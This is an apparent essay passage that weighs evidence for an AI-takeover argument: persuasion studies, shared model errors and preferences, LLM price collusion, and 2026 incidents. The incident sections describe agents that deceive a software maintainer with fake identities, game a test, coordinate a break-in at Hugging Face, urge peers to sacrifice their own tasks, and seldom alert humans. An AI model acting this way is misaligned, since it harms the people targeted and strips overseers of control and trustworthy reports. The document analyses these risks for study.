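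In an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its effect. Labelling a message as AI-generated seems to do less. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. An honest company can disclose what its chatbot is for, but an AI with a secret aim of its own would not reveal it, and the company might not know about it.

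### Attention, motives and opposition

Nearly all of these experiments used volunteers, most of them paid. Participants in the contest with experts earned about £12 an hour for reading 300-word replies about government policy, and many of them would have stopped reading if they weren't being paid. In the petition experiments, where every strategy worked fairly well, Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that a persuader's main difficulty may be getting people to talk to the AI at all.

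The conversations were also typed, which favours a persuader whose strength is how much it can say. A 294-word reply appears on a screen at once but takes about two minutes to say aloud. An AI on the telephone could not deliver claims nearly as fast as the one in the experiments, and might perform more like the slowed version, which only tied with the debaters. The human persuaders were strangers who could not use their voice, their reputation or a long friendship, and the researchers prevented them from pasting in prepared text. A canvasser at someone's front door might do much better.

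People usually had one conversation about each subject, and even Jones and colleagues gave their participants only five conversations in total. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how months of daily use would affect people.

In every case, the researchers gave the AI its goal, so the results are evidence for Premise 2 but not evidence for or against Premise 3, that an AI would have a reason to seek control. An AI with its own goal might be more dangerous than those tested, since it could look for people who were lonely or in debt, approach them at a bad moment and drop anyone who resisted. It would also have to hide this from its developer. No ethics committee would approve an experiment in which an AI tried to ruin someone, so evidence about serious harm has to come from real incidents.

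Finally, the people in these experiments heard only one persuader at a time. In an election or a boardroom, the other side responds, and it may also have an AI. The effects of two equally good persuaders might roughly cancel, as the reply about many AIs implies, or the last one to speak might win. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides had equal access to the AIs, the companies behind them could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

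## Experiments: whether separately trained models turn out alike

If two sides in a dispute each have an AI, one AI can expose the other's falsehoods only if it does not also treat them as true. Researchers have looked for such similarities by giving many models the same test questions, open-ended requests and choices between outcomes. Much of the disagreement about the results is about what to compare them with. Any two models that answer the same question in English will give somewhat similar answers, so a measure of similarity means little unless we know how similar the answers would be by chance, or how similar two people's answers would be.

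### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes, covering more than 350 models. It uses models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
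|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

"Chance" here means picking at random among the wrong answers. The HELM questions have three wrong answers each and most of the Hugging Face questions have nine, so random guessers would seldom agree on the Hugging Face questions. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

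People also give the same wrong answers more often than they would by guessing at random. Two people who don't know the capital of Australia will probably both say Sydney, even if neither copied the other. Kim and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so their results do not show that models share more mistakes than people do. But if several AIs check a claim and all make the same mistake, the check fails regardless of why they share it.

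More accurate models were more likely to agree on wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis of the HELM data, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate, this rose to about 74%. Having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added about 5 points, slightly less than sharing a developer or an architecture (the basic design of the network).

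Part of this trend may come from the tests. Large sets of questions usually contain some wrong answer keys, and two good models that both give the true answer to such a question count as making the same mistake. As models improve, these cases make up a larger share of their remaining "errors". Wrong keys cannot explain everything, though. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A customer who used one to check the other would have gained very little independent checking.

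Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers by comparing them with their own, without access to the correct ones. Each judge gave weaker models higher marks than they deserved, because it accepted every wrong answer that matched its own, and it was especially generous to models from its own company. It also marked stronger models down for correct answers to questions it had got wrong. An AI that has to check another AI's claims without outside information is in the same position.

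Shared judgements can also lead every firm to reject the same people. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, which was the same at every firm, so competent human recruiters would have turned many of them down too.

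Unlike these test-takers, an AI that screens messages for manipulation has only two verdicts to choose from, so two screeners that are both wrong about a message always agree. The relevant number is how often both are wrong about the same message, which the 60% figure does not measure.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, about events whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a forecast of 70% for something that did not happen was an error of +0.7. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs of models, and Spiro concluded that the three models work like "a single oracle with noise".

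The models may have seen some outcomes in training, since some questions closed as early as 2019. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were extremely confident and right. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78 instead of 0.77.

The definition of an error creates a more serious problem. Suppose one forecaster answers 40% to every question and another always answers 60%. Neither has a view about any particular question, yet their errors have a correlation of exactly 1, because both errors change only when the outcome changes. Forecasters who are often unsure will therefore look alike by this measure. Spiro compared the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research, but a fair comparison would need individual human forecasts on the same 568 questions. A better sign of shared bias is that all three models overestimated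 the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

The models may have learned their biases from people. Spiro sorted the questions into five subjects and found that, before ChatGPT came out, the errors of human forecasters on Metaculus varied by subject in much the same way as the models' errors. The correlation was 0.87, but with only five subjects it could be due to chance. If models inherit mistakes from human text, a person who reviews a model's work will tend to miss what the model missed, and so will a second model. People were still a useful check in this case, because the Metaculus crowd's combined forecast was much more accurate than any of the three models.

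### Similar answers to open-ended requests

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests for things like slogans, stories and ideas, where no answer is wrong. The requests were based on what real users had asked for. The paper reported on 25 of the models in detail, with 50 responses from each model to each request.

Jiang and colleagues compared the responses using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is close to 1 if they say nearly the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For each pair of models, responses to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, used several of the same phrases to advertise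 a line of iPhone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models said it was a river. Jiang and colleagues worried that people who keep reading such similar text will come to think alike.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues had offered only pairs of responses to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected that a blurb for an invented religion and an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air have no subject in common, so the comparison shows little more than that models stick to the subject. Jiang and colleagues concede in the current version of their paper that the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

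Schaeffer and colleagues took the original responses and measured the similarity between pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one that described time as a river and another that described it as a thief. A typical pair scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request.

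The shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. In the original study, 61% of pairs of responses scored above 0.8 for similarity, even with a setting meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. But the 61% figure comes from repeated responses by a single model. The lowest average for two different models was 0.71, about the same as for two different ideas, so the responses of some pairs of models may be hardly more alike than the request alone would make them.

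Models do converge on the river as a metaphor for time. It appeared in 80.5% of 750 new time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 models, and in 90.2% of those from 43 models in the original study. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. However, people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be faithfully reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that most respondents had used a language model.

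Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, avoided this problem by using an existing collection of answers written by volunteers. It gave them 390 requests in 13 languages, with about three human answers to each. They compared these with answers from 23 open-weight models:

| Two answers to the same request from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
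| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

Asking a second model instead of asking the first one again thus adds roughly half of the extra variety that exists between people. Different models were more alike than different people in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, where people were more alike. A single model's answers were also more repetitive, relative to people's, in languages it could translate well. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that models become more alike as they become more capable.

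The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, which might make the answers look more alike. Cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between a single model and people, but Davey and colleagues did not report the same check for comparisons across different models. Their study, presented at a workshop, does not include the leading companies' closed models.

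Users can also get more variety by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. Few people who want advice will add such instructions, so a minister and her opponent who ask two different assistants about a treaty may hear much the same case for it, even though neither AI is trying to narrow the debate.

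### The same picture of the world

Kim and colleagues suggest that models might make the same mistakes because they represent the world in similar ways. In 2024 the computer scientist Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same reality, and a good enough learner could work out that reality from either.

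A representation is the list of numbers that a network produces internally when it processes something, such as a photograph of a dog. The numbers in two networks cannot be compared directly, because the fifth number in one has nothing to do with the fifth number in the other. Researchers compare the relations between items instead. They take, for example, 1,024 pictures with captions, and give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each picture, they find the 10 other pictures whose representations are nearest to it. They do the same for its caption and count how many of the 10 neighbours match. The score for the two models is the average overlap:

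score = (1/n) × Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where n is the number of items, k is the number of neighbours, and N_A(i) is the set of k items nearest to item i in model A. If 3 of the 10 neighbours match for every item, the score is 0.3. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is about 0.01 here.

This score depends only on which items are neighbours. A stricter measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses the numerical similarities between all pairs of items. Two models can both place a dog nearer to a cat than to a truck and still get a low CKA score if they differ in how much nearer. Huh and colleagues reported that more capable models were more alike on both kinds of measure.

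Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone can produce such an increase. Larger networks represent each test item with a longer list of numbers, and for a fixed number of items, longer lists give higher CKA scores even if the numbers are random. Larger networks also have more layers, or stages of processing, each with its own representation. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. More layers mean more comparisons, and the best of 1,000 comparisons tends to be higher than the best of 100 by chance.

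To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that the captions no longer belonged to the pictures, then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best match. They counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data could produce. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that capable models converge on which things are close to which, but not on the distances between them. They named this weaker claim after Plato's student Aristotle.

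Researchers disagree about whether the likeness stops at close neighbours. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues linked all the items in each model into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, like connecting a group of towns with the least cable. More capable models tended to share more of the links, which suggests that their overall layouts are also alike. The match was weaker when You and colleagues also required the shared links to have matching lengths.

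In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local measurement. But they think Gröger and colleagues may have corrected too much. For the first generation of Meta's Llama models, the correction turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They therefore consider the claim of global likeness still open.

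Agreement about neighbours also depends on the size of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) used collections of up to about 15 million items. With so many candidates, the vision model and the language model could each find a closer match for an item, but often no longer the same one. Among a thousand photographs, the nearest to a dog on a beach may be the only other dog. Among 15 million there may be thousands of dogs on beaches, and the choice between them can depend on details that the captions leave out. Shi and colleagues reply that at least part of the drop in agreement occurs because a fixed number of neighbours covers a shorter distance in a larger collection.

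This work mostly compares image models with language models that are several generations old, so it doesn't show how alike today's leading chatbots are. It supports the modest claim that capable networks group things in similar ways. If they also group people and motives similarly, one developer's AI is less likely to understand people in a way that its rivals cannot, which counts against Premise 1, that one system gets far ahead. But a shared understanding could also help an AI deceive its rivals, because it could predict what they would find plausible.

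### The same preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what models value. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because a model might favor whichever came first.

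They then looked for a set of scores, called utilities, that would account for the choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ is the function that turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x is better than y by 1 on average and both spreads are 0.5, the fraction is about 1.4, and the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

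Utilities can't describe a model that prefers a parrot to money, money to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like this, and utilities predicted these models' choices better than those of small models. More capable models also had more similar utilities, including across model families. Mazeika and colleagues call this "utility convergence" and suspect that it comes from training on much of the same text.

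Feedback training could also produce similar preferences, even if the original text did not, because developers use it to train their models towards similar ideas of a helpful and harmless assistant. Some of the trend may also just be a reduction in noise. A weak model that only partly understands the questions will give partly random answers, so its utilities will not closely resemble those of other models. As models got better at understanding the questions, their utilities would look more alike even if their underlying preferences had always been equally similar.

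Similar preferences are dangerous only if they are bad, and Mazeika and colleagues' results are mixed. More capable models were more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. Models moderately favoured other kinds of power, with no trend as capability increased. More capable models were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had changed. This fits Bostrom's prediction that an agent will have a reason to protect its goals, although Mazeika and colleagues note that it doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

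The exchange rates between lives seem to depend heavily on how they are measured. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o valued lives from different countries equally when it could give a neutral answer, but that the ranking of countries returned when it had to favour one side. Letting models reason before they answer also brings the exchange rates much closer to equality, as Mazeika has acknowledged. A person forced to say which of two strangers should die would also give an answer, but it would be a poor guide to that person's values.

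A model may not have a single set of preferences to measure. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' judgements depend on the wording and order of the options, and proposes that one model's choices reflect several rankings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the context in which a company deploys a model changes the preferences it expresses. If so, two copies of one model might differ more when one is deployed at a bank and the other at a hospital than two different models do when they answer the same questionnaire.

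It's also unclear whether the measured preferences affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities with the same statistical model and confirmed that they predicted most of the models' other choices. It then gave each model pairs of tasks that were identical except for the outcome of success, which the model had rated highly in one version and poorly in the other. Judges compared the finished work without knowing which outcome was at stake. If the model cared about the outcomes, it should have done better work for the one it preferred. Across a planned 8,400 comparisons, the paper found a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour.

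Mazeika and colleagues had some evidence on the other side. When they asked models open questions, such as which painting in a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But these answers are still only stated preferences, and a person can sincerely say he would save a painting yet do nothing to protect it.

These criticisms do not show that the models' stated preferences differ, so Mazeika and colleagues' finding that they are similar still counts against assuming that each new AI's values are drawn separately from a range of possible values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein made that assumption in their thought experiment about friendly and hostile AIs.

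### Acting together

AIs could cooperate against people even if their values differ. A study of "peer preservation" at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning reported that some models acted to prevent the shutdown of other models. The main objection is that a model in an invented scenario may be acting out a familiar story rather than showing loyalty to other AIs.

Cooperation between sellers is easier to recognise, because economists can calculate what prices would be if the sellers competed. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested language models as pricing agents in a simulated market. In their main experiments, two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival sellers over many rounds. Each agent could see past prices and write notes to itself for later rounds, but the agents could not message each other. The researchers told each agent to maximise its long-run profit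 and did not mention collusion.

The agents nevertheless settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went. The agents' written plans suggested that they avoided cutting prices partly because they expected cuts to start a price war. The same reasoning makes cooperation possible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

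Since both agents ran on the same model, the experiment does not show whether models from different developers would collude as easily. But programs don't need to resemble a human-trained model to collude. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues published a similar result for much simpler programs, which began with no knowledge of markets and learned what to charge by trial and error. When one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the higher price.

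Raising prices together is much easier than taking power together. Each pricing agent could see immediately whether the other had cheated, and the owners of both would have been happy with the profits. AIs that plotted against people would have to hide from their owners, who could switch them off, and they might not be able to tell whether the others were cooperating. The most worrying part of the pricing result is that the agents did not need to communicate, so a regulator would have had no messages to find.

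### Failing to notice, or joining in

The strongest evidence is for shared errors. These do not give an AI a reason to turn against people, but they could help an AI that already had a reason. For example, it could spread a false claim about a political candidate that other models also tended to believe. A voter who checked the claim with a second assistant would get confirmation, and might then be more confident than if he had never checked. This supports Premise 5, that no comparable system stops the AI, even if the other assistants are trying to help the voter and there is no conspiracy.

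Other AIs would join in only if they had hostile aims of their own or something to gain from cooperating. The evidence for shared aims is much weaker, because it comes mostly from stated choices that may not affect behaviour, and when those choices concern coercive power, they favour people. The pricing experiments show that AIs can cooperate in ways that harm others when it is profitable, but those AIs were serving their owners' interests. On present evidence, other AIs are therefore more likely to fail to notice a manipulator than to knowingly take its side.

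Shared errors may also be hard to remove. If Spiro is right that they come from human text, every developer's model will have them, because every developer has to rely on human writing. A developer has more control over the feedback that shapes its model's behaviour, but if it copies a competitor's training methods, or trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model, it may copy their faults too.

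## Incidents: AI systems influencing people and acting together outside the laboratory

In most of the experiments on persuasion and cooperation, the people had agreed to take part and the researchers chose the AI's goal. In several incidents since 2025, AI systems have influenced people who had not agreed to take part in anything, or have worked together when their developer meant to keep them apart. In some cases, an AI or the people running it deliberately tried to change what someone thought or did. In others, the AI gained influence unintentionally, because its training had rewarded answers that users liked. This unintended influence may reach far more people than the deliberate kind, although it doesn't fit the usual picture of a manipulator.

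### Fake identities and a software maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and also gave them access to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, to which anyone can propose changes. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

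The agent planned this influence to complete its challenge. AISI had not told it to deceive anyone, but had not forbidden it either. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but in others it behaved this way even though it had everything it needed. This supports a weak form of Premise 3, that an AI would have a reason to seek control, because an AI may try to manipulate people just to complete a difficult task, even if it doesn't want power.

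The attempt failed, so it is poor evidence for Premise 2, that an AI will become very good at manipulation. People have done better with similar methods, though with more time than the few days AISI's agent had. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to XZ Utils, a file-compression program, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed its overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan got that control and added a back door, which a Microsoft engineer happened to discover in 2024 before it had spread widely.

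However, an agent can try many maintainers and needs to succeed with only one. AISI concluded that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, although it was used in only 43 of the runs. These figures do not give a reliable rate even for this test, because one agent's sustained effort produced most of the actions. That agent also left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour.

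AISI's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, leaves open whether the agent knew that the people were real. An AI that thinks it is in a game may lie more readily, but a maintainer who believed the lies would still have approved real malicious code.

### AI comments on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to influence people without telling them. Between late 2024 and early 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts used invented identities, including those of a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some of the comments, the researchers first used a model to estimate the other user's age, sex and politics from that user's earlier posts.

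Forum members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that the AI's comments received deltas three to six times as often as people's comments did. They never published the study. The comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage, because many people on the forum write a quick remark and leave, while the AI wrote a full argument every time. The people it persuaded had also come to the forum to hear arguments against their opinions.

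The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. They objected that nobody had consented and that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it, that asking for consent would have made the experiment useless, and that society needed to know how persuasive AI was in real discussions. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

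The moderators had the better case, because someone arguing about sexual violence with a supposed survivor has a strong reason to want to know that the survivor doesn't exist. But the experiment offers some support for Premise 2 outside the laboratory, since the AI changed the views of people who did not know they were in a study. It doesn't support Premise 3, because the researchers supplied the aim. They even deceived the AI by telling it that the users had consented.

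### Influence that nobody planned

GPT-4o influenced many of its users without, as far as anyone knows, trying to. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up ratings. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. OpenAI quickly brought the model back for paying customers. In January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month. Users protested again, but OpenAI removed it.

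GPT-4o had very loyal supporters because people had rewarded warm and agreeable answers, and their protests kept it in use for about six more months. This is some evidence for Premise 4, that manipulation is enough to get control, because users' attachment to a model changed its developer's decision. But the company kept the power to switch the model off and eventually did so, after most customers had moved on. A model that deliberately tried to stay in use might have done better, for example by helping its users coordinate their protests.

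In January 2026, Anthropic published a study of about 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an AI to identify conversations that could lead people to give up their own judgement. In roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, they found a severe risk that the user would come to believe something false. In about 1 in 2,100, there was a severe risk that the user would adopt Claude's value judgements in place of their own, such as whether their partner was behaving badly. In about 1 in 6,000, there was a severe risk that the user would let Claude decide how they acted. Some users sent messages written by Claude to people they were close to and later regretted it.

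Even the rarest of these, a severe risk of the user acting against their own judgement, would occur in about 17,000 conversations a day if a chatbot had 100 million. However, the study measured the potential for harm, and Sharma and colleagues could seldom tell what happened after a conversation ended.

The users typically invited this influence by asking Claude what to do, and Claude told them. They also rated these conversations more favourably than others, so a developer that trained a model on their ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse. Ratings were lower when people appeared to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements, but people who appeared to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations favourably. User feedback might therefore correct bad advice but not false beliefs.

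Claude did not appear to be seeking power in these conversations, but an AI that was seeking power could start by influencing the people who already ask it how to run their lives.

### The Hugging Face incident

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed how the agents had cooperated. They did this work for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

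The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

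Some agents stuck on such tasks found they could leave messages for one another in software they all used. One posted a request for help on 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were writing to each other. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that a grader would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and received full marks.

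OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions to their tasks. The two motives are hard to separate. Wijk and colleagues used an AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and it classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test and had no apparent plan to rule anyone.

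Even so, their behaviour fits Bostrom's claim that very different goals can lead to similar intermediate aims. The AI found a broader interest in gaining access or shared computing resources in 66 of the 100. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, but hoped to find something useful. This is better evidence for Premise 3 than a model's answers to a questionnaire, because the agents acted on these aims and nobody had asked them to. But it doesn't show that an AI with a modest goal would go on to seek control of a society.

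### Whether the copies acted as one agent

About 95% of the attackers were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. KatjaGrace argued in 2014 that the instances of an AI would not be a strategic unit, because different parties would control them. In this incident, one company controlled all the copies and tried to keep them separate, but hundreds of them organised themselves.

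The agents divided up the work and appointed coordinators. One agent with a large computing budget gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that could be traced to that agent. The agents also understood very short messages surprisingly easily, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models.

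Some agents risked their own tasks to help the others. When agents were running out of computing budget, coordinators recruited them for experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing. One agent hesitated, and another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the hesitant agent's score was already worthless and that the information would help hundreds of others. The hesitant agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in. AIs can therefore be persuaded as well as persuade, and a manipulator could recruit other AIs this way without changing their weights.

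But the agents did not behave like parts of a single mind. They interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Another agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. OpenAI describes the group as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence", but like a badly run company, a poorly coordinated group can still do much more than any one member.

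About 500 of the 1,200 agents took no part in the attack, but timing explains this better than independent decisions by the copies. Of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack, over 90% quickly joined, so at most about 50 stayed out. Most of the other non-participants had presumably stopped running before the attack began or found the board after the attack had died down. Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused outright, which it did because it considered the attack malicious.

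Cooperation was also unusually easy in this case. A general method of cheating would have helped every agent that had an impossible task, and one agent's success would not have hurt the others. Copies of a model working for opposite sides in a lawsuit would not share an interest like this. The incident shows that copies can become close to a single agent when their tasks agree, but it is weak evidence about what they would do if their tasks conflicted.

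OpenAI traces the habit to training that taught its models to work in teams through an official tool. In rare cases, the agents also found unofficial ways to communicate, and the training reinforced this. Other developers that train agents to work in teams could produce the same habit. However, both models in the attack came from OpenAI, so the incident doesn't show that systems from rival companies would work together.

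### Whether anything stopped them

The agents did little to restrain one another. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or might be unethical, but few held back because of this. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. The evidence on shared errors suggests that other AIs might fail to notice a dangerous AI, but these agents noticed and usually joined in. That is a bigger problem for the argument that many AIs will keep one another in check, although a rival company's AI would have had less reason to help.

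The agents did block one attempt to influence a person. One agent asked the others for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. An AI that is willing to break into computers therefore may not be equally willing to manipulate people. Two weeks later, however, AISI's agent did not show this restraint.

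Human oversight was slow. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to agents using an earlier message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. The attack lost most of its strength early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at the same time, including all the main coordinators the investigators identified. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the agents stopped. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm that led to the discovery.

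A different arrangement of AIs might have caught the attack. OpenAI offers its customers a system in which one model reviews another's risky actions before they happen. OpenAI reports that in preliminary tests on records of the attack, this system flagged most of the dangerous actions. The reply about many AIs is therefore more plausible when one AI has the job of checking another and somebody has switched it on.

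### How much the reports can establish

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI had also removed safeguards that its customers' versions have. In preliminary experiments, its ordinary product setup could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about takeover, because a developer's newest and most capable model runs inside the company first, often with fewer safeguards.

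Incident reports show that something can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. Investigators find the cases that leave records or set off alarms, and the most striking cases get the most attention. Successful manipulation may never be reported. If the maintainer had believed the fake identities, the incident might have gone unreported until the malicious code did damage.

The organisations that report incidents also have their own interests to protect. OpenAI set the dates for the outside investigation, agreed the questions with the investigators and could remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and state that the report discloses every removal by OpenAI that was important to those conclusions. They took no payment, though they used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that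 their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a full investigation should address both, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted OpenAI to grant the kind of access American air-crash investigators have, and suggested that the law might have to require it.

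Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. Many of the transcripts were far too long for them to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis and checked what they could. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had written a misleading description of a malicious change. Other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the copies working for them had lied.

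## Industry records: how large the leader's lead is and how long it lasts

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic's best public model led OpenAI's by less than one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Neither company had the kind of lead that Premise 1 describes, in which one AI system gets far ahead of all the others. The index covers more than three years of competition between leading models, so it can show how large leads have been and how quickly rivals closed them.

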